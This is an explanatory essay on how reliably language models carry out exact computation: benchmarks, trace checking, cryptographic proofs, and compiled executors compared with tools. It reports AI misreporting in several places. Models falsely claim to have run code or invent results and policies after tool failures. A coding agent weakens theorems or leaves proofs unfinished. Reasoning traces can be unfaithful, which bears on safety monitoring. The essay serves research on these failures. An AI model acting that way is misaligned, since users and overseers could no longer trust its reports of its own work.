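Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that isolates the effect of this training on an 8-billion-parameter version of the model. Adding the Python traces raised its score on CRUXEval, a test that asks for the output of functions 3 to 13 lines long, from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent, so better execution did not make it better at fixing bugs. CRUXEval checks only the final output, so the 73.9 percent does not measure how many intermediate states the model predicts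 correctly.

Chen and colleagues' own test does include intermediate states. It has 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs, and the models cannot run code or use other tools. One program reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates several variables after each character. The models must predict its output for two inputs, one with five characters and one with 1,002. For the longer input, they must also give the values of three variables after 501 characters and again at the end of the loop.

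| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

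Written reasoning again improves results greatly. Even so, the best model gets nearly a quarter of the long runs wrong, which is far from exact execution. The test did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models.

In the Python cases, switching to the longer input changed 339 of the high-reasoning models' answers from right to wrong and only 26 from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues warn that longer inputs also lead to larger numbers and different paths through the program, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. The questions about variables are harder partly because the model must give every value correctly and in a structured format.

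### Unaided arithmetic and Sudoku in 2026

Multiplication remains difficult for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solved more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications under this condition, but the frontier models could not do five-digit multiplication. These results don't measure what the models can calculate when they write out the steps.

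The mistakes follow patterns. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the last digits wrong, they usually got its parity right, so they might write 4 instead of 8 but were less likely to write 5. Errors in the leading digits were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. If larger models make similar errors, several attempts at one problem could produce the same wrong answer, which would make voting less effective.

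Sudoku is harder in another way, because the model has to find a solution as well as carry out steps. Progress on it has been extremely fast. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection that requires long chains of deduction, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). By October, newer models were solving about half of the 50 puzzles in a second test:

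| Model | Solved | Average tokens per puzzle | Average cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 |

The failures include 14 puzzles on which Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 tokens, and 6 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and 11 by GPT-6.1 Sol that ended in provider errors. Excluding these, Astra solved 34 of 44 puzzles and Opus 27 of 36, or roughly three quarters each. This way of counting is generous, since the puzzles on which a model runs out of tokens are probably the hardest. Fifty puzzles are too few to establish whether Astra or Opus is better.

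Most of the wrong grids broke a basic rule, such as by repeating a digit in a row, which a program could detect immediately. The same models solved 96 to 100 percent of the puzzles in a smaller, snowflake-shaped variant, so a high score on one kind of Sudoku is weak evidence of performance on harder kinds. The paper's own network, which has only about 800,000 parameters and was trained specifically for Sudoku, solves 99.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with the help of a search.

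The models did worse on mazes drawn on a 30-by-30 character grid. Astra and Opus each solved 26 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12 percent. They often found a path that was not the shortest. They also frequently wrote a row with 29 characters instead of 30, an execution error unrelated to finding the path.

### Rare errors that benchmarks cannot rule out

A benchmark run with no errors, such as the perfect score of Sah's Qwen circuit, only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Researchers would need about 300 million steps without a mistake to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 million steps go wrong.

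Even the million-move run falls well short of that. If the moves count as independent tests, the run shows with 95 percent confidence that MAKER's error rate after voting is below about one in 350,000 moves. At exactly that rate, another million-move run would have only a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The true rate is probably much lower, but the evidence for this is the voting calculation, which holds only if errors in separate calls are nearly independent.

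An average can also hide near-total failure on one type of case. Chen and colleagues included 30 cases that use the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best setting answered 6 of the 120 questions about the routine correctly, and the other six settings answered none. GPT-5.6 Sol's 93 percent on short runs would therefore be a poor guide for a user who needed that routine.

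Real procedures make this problem worse because they repeat steps. A model that fails on a difficult kind of step can still score 99.9 percent on a benchmark if only one question in 1,000 includes that step. If a program has that step inside a loop, the model must perform it on every pass and could fail nearly every time it runs the program.

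## What a replayable trace proves

A benchmark estimates how often a system fails, but a user who depends on one calculation wants to know whether that run contained a mistake. If the system left a trace, an ordinary program can repeat the steps and check them against the trace.

### Comparing every step

For a compiled machine, the check goes in this order:

1. Fix the program, the input, the weights and the number format. A match in FP32 is no evidence about the same weights in BF16.
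2. Run the reference interpreter on the same program and input, and record the machine's state after each instruction.
3. Compare the transformer's trace with this record at every step, including the program counter and memory as well as the output.
4. Stop at the first difference, which locates the instruction that went wrong.
5. Repeat the check on inputs that reach each opcode, both outcomes of each branch, and boundary values such as the highest address or a sum that carries from one byte to the next.

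Suppose a transformer with a faulty adder runs a program for (7 + 5) × 0 + 4:

| Step | Instruction | Reference stack | Transformer's stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | push 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | push 5 | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |
| 3 | add | 12 | **13** |
| 4 | push 0 | 12, 0 | 13, 0 |
| 5 | multiply | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | push 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 7 | add | 4 | 4 |

Both runs end with 4, so a test of final answers would miss the fault. If the program multiplied by 1 instead of 0, the answers would be 16 and 17, and that test would catch it. The trace comparison stops at step 3. Step 4 also differs from the reference, but only because the 13 carried over from step 3. The transformer pushed the 0 correctly. To look for further faults, a tester can restart the reference from the transformer's state after the error.

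AbdelStark's *Transformer VM* documents llm-provable-computer, a project that already supports this kind of comparison. It compiles small assembly programs into transformer weights, runs each program in up to four engines and can stop at the first disagreement. One engine is an ordinary interpreter, and the other three run the compiled transformer with different software. If the compiler calculated a wrong weight, all three would probably repeat the error, so the comparison with the interpreter matters most. Even that comparison would miss a mistake that the compiler and the interpreter share.

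A complete match proves that this run followed the machine's rules, as the reference interpreter defines them. Another input might still trigger a fault, and the program itself might be wrong. Suppose a user asks how many days an exhibition is open if it runs from 3 to 10 March, including both dates. The answer is 8. A program that computes 10 − 3 gives 7, even if the transformer runs it correctly. Whoever wrote the program may have forgotten to add 1 or misread the question as asking for the number of days between the dates. Either way, the trace would be the same and would match the reference.

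### Tests, exhaustive checks and proofs

Testers can try more inputs, but other methods can cover inputs that nobody has run:

| Method | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step tests | The runs that someone tried | A fault that none of those runs reaches |
| Exhaustive check of a finite rule table | Every step of every run, if a step depends only on the table | Errors in the software that applies the rules |
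| Certificate for one compilation | One compiled program, on all its inputs | Anything missing from the mathematical model of the machine |
| Proof of the compiler | Every program, on all its inputs | Anything missing from the mathematical model of the machine |

The last two rows come from work on ordinary compilers. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that translates a small programming language into machine instructions. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the compiler and its proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The basic translation has a general proof of correctness. The optimizations, which change more often, instead produce a certificate each time they run. A checker, which has also been proved correct, rejects the optimization if its certificate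 fails.

Rinard still found tests useful. In one case, a comparison with a reference version of the program revealed that the compiled code for remainders overwrote a number before it had finished using it. The proof would eventually have caught that error. But another comparison revealed that the compiler was storing values in register x18, which macOS reserves. A proof could easily have missed this, because its model of the machine described the hardware but not the operating system.

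A proof for a transformer compiler could have the same weakness. A theorem that assumed exact real-number arithmetic could be valid for a quadratic-key lookup that fails at address 4,097 in FP32. The proof's model of the machine would have to include rounding and the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

Someone also has to read the theorem to check that it is the one the user needed, because Lean can confirm only that the proof supports it. When proofs became difficult, Rinard's agent sometimes weakened the conclusion, added assumptions or left part of the proof unfinished.

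### Checking all 2,027 rules of a universal machine

Exhaustive checking can work even for a trained language model, if each step depends on very little input. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) used it to argue that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 could simulate any computer program. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the method still applies.

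The simulated machine is a Lag system, whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the rule for A B is C, the string A B D becomes B D C. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system can simulate any Turing machine. They then applied their construction to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. The universal machine has 15 states and two tape symbols, and the resulting Lag system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, which lets the string grow.

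The language model applies one rule at a time. Its system prompt contains copies of the complete rule set, and each call adds the next two symbols from the string. Schuurmans and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which gives greedy decoding, and fixed the random seeds. After some experimentation, they found a single prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

This finite check covers runs of any length because a call never includes the rest of the string, so even a billion-step run only repeats cases from the same table. Few of the systems described earlier allow such a check. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment, the model received the positions of 20 disks, which have nearly 3.5 billion legal arrangements. Percepta's transformer reads a trace that keeps growing, so it has no fixed list of inputs.

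To get from the rule checks to a universal computer, the argument also needs the following:

- **The model must repeat its checked answers.** Fixed seeds do not guarantee this on a shared server, where the batch size can change the rounding, and the provider can replace the model.
- **Software must manage the string.** It moves the two-symbol window, adds each output to the far end and stops when a halting symbol appears. Ordinary decoding instead puts each new token directly after the text that the model has just read.
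- **The memory must be able to grow without limit.** Any real computer would eventually run out.
- **The mathematics must hold.** The argument relies on the translation from Turing machine to Lag system and on an earlier proof, by Neary and Woods, that the 15-state machine is universal.

Schuurmans and colleagues also rely on the Church-Turing thesis to extend the conclusion from Turing machines to all algorithms. The thesis is the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure.

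The software only moves symbols around, and Schuurmans and colleagues regard it as a natural extension of ordinary decoding. But they prove that if every step could add only one symbol, the system would no longer be universal, because its memory could never grow. The universal computer is therefore the model together with this software, which fits the argument by Cui and colleagues that universality belongs to the whole system.

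It is also a spectacularly slow computer. If the string has $n$ symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the left takes $2n$ calls to the model, but moving it one place to the right usually takes

$$n(n-1)^2 + 3n$$

For a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to the left and 980,400 to the right.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, later reduced the system to 1,857 rules and checked them all on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. Anyone can download that model's weights, so other people can keep the exact version and repeat the test. This is a considerable improvement on using a model that only its owner can run.

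They also got networks with random, untrained weights to apply all 1,857 rules. They trained only an encoder, which translates the symbols into inputs for the network, and a decoder, which translates its outputs back. Universality in this sense therefore has little to do with how capable a language model is. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that models fail reasoning tests because the right prompt is hard to find, not because of a limit on what the models can compute. That may be true in principle, but their check applies only when the model sees two symbols at a time. It doesn't show that a model can keep track of a long procedure in one conversation.

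### Cryptographic proof that a run happened

All of these checks require access to the system. A user who receives a result from someone else's computer could repeat the whole run, but this takes as much computation as the original. A type of cryptographic proof called a STARK can let the user verify with much less work that the run took place.

The prover arranges the trace as a table with one row for each step. In AbdelStark's project, the columns include the program counter, the memory and the accumulator, a register that holds the current result. Each instruction becomes an equation between neighbouring rows. If $A$ is the accumulator, the equation for "add 5" is

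$$A_{\text{next}} - A - 5 = 0$$

If the accumulator goes from 7 to 12, the left side is 0. If it goes from 7 to 13, the left side is 1 and the equation fails. Further equations fix the first and last rows. The prover then encodes the table as polynomials, so that one broken equation would affect the encoding almost everywhere, and publishes fingerprints of the encoded data so that nobody can change it later. The verifier checks a few randomly chosen places and would probably detect a false table.

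The result is therefore extremely likely rather than certain, and how likely depends on the settings. *Transformer VM*'s default settings have an estimated security of only 4 bits, so a forger could expect to succeed after about 16 attempts. A profile called production-v1 raises this to 32 bits, or about four billion attempts, which is still low by cryptographic standards. An optional strict mode rejects anything below 80 bits. With production-v1, proving a run of a 103-step Fibonacci program takes about 29 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as long as the run itself, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

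AbdelStark states that the proof covers the virtual machine's execution of its instructions, but not the transformer's attention or matrix multiplications. To check the transformer, the software runs it alongside the ordinary interpreter before creating a proof, and stops if the two disagree. The verifier repeats this comparison.

This is a sensible boundary, but it gives up much of the benefit of a STARK. The cryptographic proof is quick to check even for a long run, whereas repeating the comparison means running the whole program again. A user who needs only the program's result gains nothing from the transformer, because a proof of the interpreter's run would also establish that result. The proof system also supports only hard-max attention and does not yet fully cover the instructions for comparisons and bitwise logic.

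Espejel and Stark, in *why transformers fit starks*, argue that transformers and STARKs suit each other because a transformer generating text repeats one kind of state change, as a STARK trace does. They do not claim that this makes STARKs better than every other method of proving what a neural network computed. Both have a professional interest in STARKs, since Espejel works at the Starknet Foundation and Stark at StarkWare.

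The equations can also be wrong. Suppose a machine has a zero flag $z$, which should be 1 when the accumulator $A$ is 0 and 0 otherwise, and the only equation for it is $zA = 0$. This forces $z$ to be 0 whenever $A$ is nonzero. But when $A$ is 0, the equation allows either value, so a dishonest prover could choose the wrong one and make the program skip a jump. The verifier would accept a run that broke the machine's rules, even though the cryptography worked as intended.

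Ruling out such gaps requires a separate proof. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used Lean to prove that the equations StarkWare uses for its Cairo virtual machine are sound, meaning that any solution to them corresponds to a genuine run. *A verified algebraic representation of Cairo program execution* (2021) describes similar work on an earlier encoding. AbdelStark's project has an experimental version that uses the same prover, S-two, but its machine has its own instructions and equations, so the Cairo proof does not apply to it.

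### Right answers with invalid reasoning

In a compiled trace, the tokens are the machine's memory. If someone changed the 8 in Percepta's trace for 3 + 5 to a 9 before the output instruction read it, the machine should output 9. Language models also write intermediate steps and read them back, but no designer has specified how each step affects the next.

*State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes the reasoning tokens, which carry information from one step of the model's computation to the next, from the reasoning text, which is what a person understands when reading them as English. A token can carry useful information even if its sentence poorly describes what the model is doing.

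There is good evidence that the tokens carry information, mostly in the intermediate results rather than the words around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from written solutions, and performance barely changed. It also trained models to store each intermediate number in a special token that a person could not read. This worked better than ordinary text for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but less well on another type of problem that involved larger numbers.

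In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that a readable trace can be misleading. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples included a path and a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and a list of finished squares. The trace records every change to these lists.

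Because A* has exact rules, a program can check whether a generated trace obeys them. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker marks a trace invalid if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a square that was not on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. A path is correct if it reaches the goal through open squares, even if it is not the shortest.

A model trained and tested on mazes without loops found a correct path 79.9 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of those answers had a valid trace. A model trained and tested on mazes with randomly placed walls found a correct path only 56.2 percent of the time, and 81.1 percent of those answers had a valid trace, so nearly a fifth of its correct answers came with an invalid trace.

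The gap widened on harder problems. For this test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 loop-free mazes for which A* needs traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 tokens | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

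They then trained new models on swapped traces, which paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. These models never produced a valid trace for a correct path, but on loop-free mazes they found a correct path 83.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on paths alone found one 10.0 percent of the time. On the mazes with random walls, models trained on swapped traces found a correct path 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for those trained on correct traces.

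Something about producing a trace helped the models, even though its content had no connection to the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Accuracy fell when they swapped only a small share of the traces, but it recovered as the share approached 100 percent.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably improve the traces either. For the model trained on random walls, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Commercial reasoning models are often trained in a similar way, with a reward only for the final answer.

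These experiments have limits. One illegal operation among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid, so the 97.7 percent figure suggests the model learned to imitate A* quite well on familiar mazes. An invalid trace may still contain correct information that the model used. Small networks trained on mazes may also differ from large language models, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

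The evidence on large models suggests the same but is harder to interpret, because English has no exact rules for a program to check. Valmeekam and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues that warns against treating written reasoning as a faithful account of a model's computation. Models can also do some multiplication without writing any steps, as described earlier, so the text does not record all of their calculation. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes that users of some production models see only a summary of the intermediate tokens.

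There is therefore a strong case against assuming that reasoning text is faithful, though it is much less clear how often the text misleads in current large models. Valmeekam and colleagues go further and argue that people should not rely on reasoning text for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation. They recommend having an independent party verify the answers instead.

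For some tasks, a checker doesn't need to know whether the trace is faithful. Suppose a language model adds a list of numbers and writes the running total after each one in a fixed format. A program can check that the total starts at zero and that each line adds the right number to the line before. If every line passes, the last total is correct, even if the model arrived at it in some other way. The program must take the answer from that last line, because the model could state a different number in its reply.

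## Choosing between compiled weights, an external tool and the model's own reasoning

To answer a question that needs exact computation, the model has to interpret the question, write the program or pick out the numbers, decide to invoke an executor, and report the result after the executor runs. Compiled weights and external tools differ mainly in where the execution happens, so a fair comparison has to include the steps before and after it.

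### Perfect execution removes one source of error

This example starts with 1,000 requests and uses an executor that never makes a mistake. The other rates are illustrative, and each applies only to requests that passed every earlier stage.

| Stage | Success rate | Requests lost | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the question | 97% | 30 | 970 |
| Write the program or operands | 99% | 10 | 960 |
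| Decide to invoke the executor | 98% | 19 | 941 |
| Execute | 100% | 0 | 941 |
| Report the result | 99.5% | 5 | 936 |

The overall success rate is the product:

$$0.97 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 1 \times 0.995 \approx 0.936$$

Even with a perfect executor, 64 requests in 1,000 fail. If the executor were as accurate as Sah's Granite circuit in BF16, at 99.17 percent, about eight more would fail. Raising the first rate from 97 to 99 percent would prevent 19 of the original 64 failures, so once execution is nearly perfect, improving the other stages prevents more failures.

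A model that reasons its way to the answer doesn't have to write a program or invoke an executor. With the other rates unchanged, it does better than the executor route if it gets the calculation right more than about 97 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.98). Answering 3 + 5 directly is therefore sensible, but a procedure of 10,000 steps usually needs an executor.

The product slightly underestimates the executor route's success rate, because a model that does not invoke the executor may still answer correctly. If it did so 86 percent of the time, about 16 of the 19 requests counted as failures at that stage would succeed.

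### What a code tool adds to accuracy

That 86 percent is close to what Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave language models 300 one-operation arithmetic problems, such as a multiplication, a logarithm or a power, and asked for the result to three decimal places. Six of the models averaged about 86 percent accuracy without a tool and 99.8 percent with a code executor.

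These were mostly the smaller and cheaper models from each company, so the best current models may gain less. The problems were also easy to turn into code, since each needs only one line. Models would be more likely to write a wrong program for a harder task.

Sah's tests on six-digit arithmetic suggest the same. As a baseline for Granite, Sah used ordinary software to recognise the equations and pass them to Python. This router answered every problem correctly, while the unmodified model answered 15.67 percent correctly. With the compiled circuit in BF16, the first whole number in the visible answer was correct 97.08 percent of the time.

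Writing a tool call can still be too hard for a small model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) examines whether a model's conclusion follows from an intermediate structure, such as a completed grading rubric. It reports that the mismatch between structure and conclusion almost disappears when a tool does the final calculation, because the model only has to pass the structure to the tool. But some small models could not write the rubric entries in the format the tool required.

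### Failures at the hand-over

A program can run correctly on the wrong input. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the effect of such errors by changing one argument in the first tool call made by an agent, a language model that calls tools repeatedly to complete a task. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the software might look up Manchester instead. The agent then received the Manchester result, so it could have noticed the mistake.

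Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The 52.4 percent is high partly because the prompt did not tell the models which parameters each tool needed. When a panel of language models graded the same runs, the increase was only 2.5 percentage points. The panel had descriptions of the tasks but not the correct values. A developer who relied on its grades would have missed most of the increase in errors.

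Bad calls are also common in software engineering. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs, selected from a public collection, in which agents try to fix bugs. It confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among about 121,000 actions, or about 8 per 100. About four fifths of the selected runs had failed, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. About half of the bad calls failed during execution, and the surrounding software rejected the rest. Both kinds produce an error, unlike a valid call with a wrong argument, such as the wrong city.

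Models sometimes output tool results without calling a tool. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce described cases in which OpenAI's o3 generated false claims of having run code. In Gurram's later tests of 13 mostly older models, the share of runs whose output included tool results when no tool had been executed ranged from 0 to 42.5 percent, depending on the model.

Much of that came from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and never executed the call. A harness that stops the model after each call and waits for the result would fix this without any change to the model.

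Models can also invent results when a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned something unusable. The models responded dishonestly in 14.10 percent of cases, either by asserting a value that the tool's data could not support or by citing a made-up policy or limitation as the reason for declining.

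When a failed tool returned the status "error", none of the responses was dishonest. When it returned "ok" with an unusable value, such as an empty, corrupted or outdated one, up to 45.3 percent were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues also examined nine frameworks for building agents and found that none included instructions for the model on handling tool failures. Developers can fix part of this problem with little effort by making their tools report failures explicitly.

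### Trusting the wrong result, or ignoring the right one

Yang and colleagues also corrupted the output of the code executor. They changed each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The 14 models gave the corrupted number as their final answer 35.5 percent of the time. On problems they could solve without a tool, the rate was still 33.5 percent.

The rate ranged from 4.9 percent for Muse Glimmer to 60.4 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. In their written reasoning, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the runs where they went on to give the corrupted number, and they often mentioned the correct value too. Across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that repeated corrupted content warned the user.

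Six models adopted 40.2 percent of the corrupted numbers when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. Yang and colleagues caution that the two conditions also differed in whether the models had access to the tool. Telling the models to verify suspicious results reduced adoption only to 30.4 percent.

A working Python interpreter rarely returns a product that is off by 40 percent, so this experiment is weak evidence of how often code tools mislead users in practice. It does show that many models provide weak protection if a tool breaks or someone tampers with it.

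Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result from a tool. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that can run Python while they solve mathematics problems. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = x^2/2 - 9$. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. A language model that reviewed the solutions attributed at least 15 percent of the errors to such cases in each of the 16 combinations of model and test set that they analysed.

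The two results are largely compatible because the problems differ. In Yang and colleagues' problems, the tool's output is the answer, but in a competition problem the model must turn the question into code and may do so badly, so it is sometimes right to doubt the output. Xu and colleagues use the model's confidence in its code to decide whether to tell it to accept the result or reconsider. This raised average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

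For a simple calculation, software can copy the executor's result directly into the answer, so the model cannot change it. The question, the program or the decision to call the executor can still be wrong.

### The case for putting the executor in the weights

Moving the executor inside the model does not remove these problems. A compiled interpreter still needs the right program, and the host model can still contradict a correct result, as when Granite's output contradicted its own circuit's answer to 5 × 250. Sah's circuits read the numbers directly from the text, so the model does not have to write code, but the Python router also does this, using the same kind of fixed pattern.

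Tzamos argues, more philosophically, that a system that cannot compute cannot truly internalise what computation is. He compares tool use to building an aeroplane, which doesn't give humans the ability to fly. But an external tool still produces the answer, and a compiled circuit doesn't give the rest of the model any understanding of arithmetic either, as Granite's copying mistakes showed.

The practical arguments are stronger.

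A model with a compiled executor is only partly self-contained. In principle, it is a single file that can run wherever its weights can run, with no separate interpreter to install. But Percepta's speed depends on a special cache outside the network, and the compact version of Sah's models needs his own runtime. For Granite, the version padded for standard software has 10.24 billion parameters, up from 3.66 billion, and needs 19.19 GiB of graphics memory, up from 6.83 GiB.

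Some services accept only a model and return only text, so a compiled executor is the only way to get exact execution there. In other settings that forbid outside code, the case for a compiled executor depends on the reason for the rule. If the rule is meant to keep programs away from private files and the network, an interpreter in the weights does that, but so does a properly isolated WebAssembly runtime. Running a program inside a transformer does not help if the concern is that nobody has reviewed it.

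A program compiled into the weights runs without interrupting text generation, whereas a tool call pauses it. If that pause lasts half a second, Percepta's machine can execute between 3,000 and 15,000 instructions in the same time, depending on how many tokens each instruction takes. Programs that execute fewer instructions could finish sooner inside the transformer, but longer ones would finish sooner with the tool.

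**Visible steps.** Tzamos calls tool use opaque because the model receives only an answer, whereas his machine emits every step. But an ordinary interpreter can print its steps too. This complete Python program does it for 3 + 5:

```
stack = []
for op, n in [("push", 3), ("push", 5), ("add", 0)]:
    if op == "push":
        stack.append(n)
    else:
        stack.append(stack.pop() + stack.pop())
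    print(op, stack)
```

An external interpreter can print `push [3]`, `push [3, 5]` and `add [8]` as it runs, and a harness could insert these lines into the model's context if the model needed them. The method for checking a compiled machine's trace already relies on an ordinary interpreter that records the same information, so being able to see the steps is a weak reason to prefer compiled weights.

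### Training through the executor

The remaining argument for compiled weights is that a developer could train a larger model through the executor. Gradient descent requires information about how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, and an ordinary interpreter does not supply it. Austegard writes on austegard.com that compiled weights are the only option for passing gradients through the computation, and suggests that this may determine whether they are more useful than a WebAssembly runtime.

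Exact lookups give almost no gradient for the address. Suppose addresses 2, 3 and 4 hold 10, 20 and 60, and a head with Percepta's quadratic keys reads address 3. With hard-max attention, changing the query from 3 to 3.1 still returns 20. The result jumps to 60 only when the query passes 3.5. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so it provides no information about whether another address would be better.

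Softmax smooths the jump but makes the head's output less accurate. The table shows that output and how fast it changes as the query moves away from 3. $\beta$ again scales the scores.

| Scale $\beta$ | Value returned | Change per unit of query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 21 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 20.001 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 20.00000006 | 0.000004 |
| Hard-max | 20 | 0 |

In this example, a scale of 5 gives a useful gradient and an error small enough to round away. But the pair of relu units described earlier, which does the rounding, is flat except between 4.25 and 4.75, so it passes back a gradient of zero at every whole number. Even without rounding, the gradient mostly reflects the two neighbouring addresses, so it doesn't point to the number the program needs if that number is at a distant address such as 900.

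The head's output does have a gradient with respect to the stored value, because changing the stored 20 to 21 would change the output to 21. But Percepta's machine turns the result of each instruction into a token before the next instruction can use it. Choosing the highest-scoring token is another discontinuous jump, which blocks the gradient from one step to the next.

Developers can replace these jumps with smooth approximations during training, but the machine they train through is then only approximate. They can also use reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward for the final answer. Reinforcement learning also works with an ordinary interpreter, and developers used it to train many of the Python-using models that Xu and colleagues tested. For programs that calculate with continuous quantities, such as a simulation of a moving object, automatic-differentiation software provides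 gradients without a transformer.

Neither Tzamos nor Austegard reports training a larger model through a compiled executor. The idea is worth testing, but it isn't a good reason to choose compiled weights today.

### The cost of the same program outside the weights

Critics can point out that an ordinary interpreter already does the same job faster. Percepta's Sudoku run allows a rough comparison, because the compiled WebAssembly solver could also run natively. If the run lasted the full three minutes at the reported speed, it contained about 5.4 million tokens. At one to five tokens per instruction, that is roughly 1.1 to 5.4 million instructions.

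A native WebAssembly runtime translates a program into the processor's own instructions. On a current desktop processor, it could plausibly execute about one billion WebAssembly instructions a second.

| | Inside the transformer | Native, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second | 6,000 to 30,000 | 1 billion |
| Time for the Sudoku solver | 3 minutes | 1 to 5 milliseconds |

The native program would be roughly 33,000 to 167,000 times as fast. Even if the estimate of native speed were ten times too high, it would still be thousands of times as fast.

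Adding two numbers takes far more arithmetic with compiled weights than on an ordinary processor, which does it with one instruction. Each token passes through seven layers with 63,504 weights in total, so a five-token addition takes more than 300,000 multiplications if the software uses every weight.

A run by oaustegard executed 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds, which is only about 14 times slower than the assumed native speed, but it probably skipped the full matrix multiplications.

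Small circuits in a language model add some overhead even when there is nothing to calculate. With Sah's circuit in Granite, reading a 512-token prompt takes 53.1 milliseconds instead of 34.3, about 55 percent longer. The Python router adds no weights to the model.

An external interpreter is also easier to update, because a developer can replace a faulty Python version without changing the language model. Adding a new circuit to the weights can alter the model's other behaviour, so the developer has to retest the model. Sah's first Granite circuit, for example, nearly halved the model's score on word problems.

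Established interpreters also have a long record of use by people who did not write them. This doesn't prove they are free of bugs, but it is much better evidence of correctness than Loom's 111 tests or experiments that one researcher ran on his own circuits.

### Deciding for a particular task

An external interpreter is therefore the best default for exact work. Whether to use something else depends first on how much harm one wrong answer would do. Suppose 6.4 percent of answers are wrong, as in the opening example, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. The expected loss is $3.20 per request, so a reliable check that costs $1 is worth having. If a mistake costs five cents, the expected loss is about a third of a cent, and the model's own reasoning may be good enough. Expected loss is a poor guide when a single error could injure someone, so a drug dose needs an independent check even if the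 system is nearly always right.

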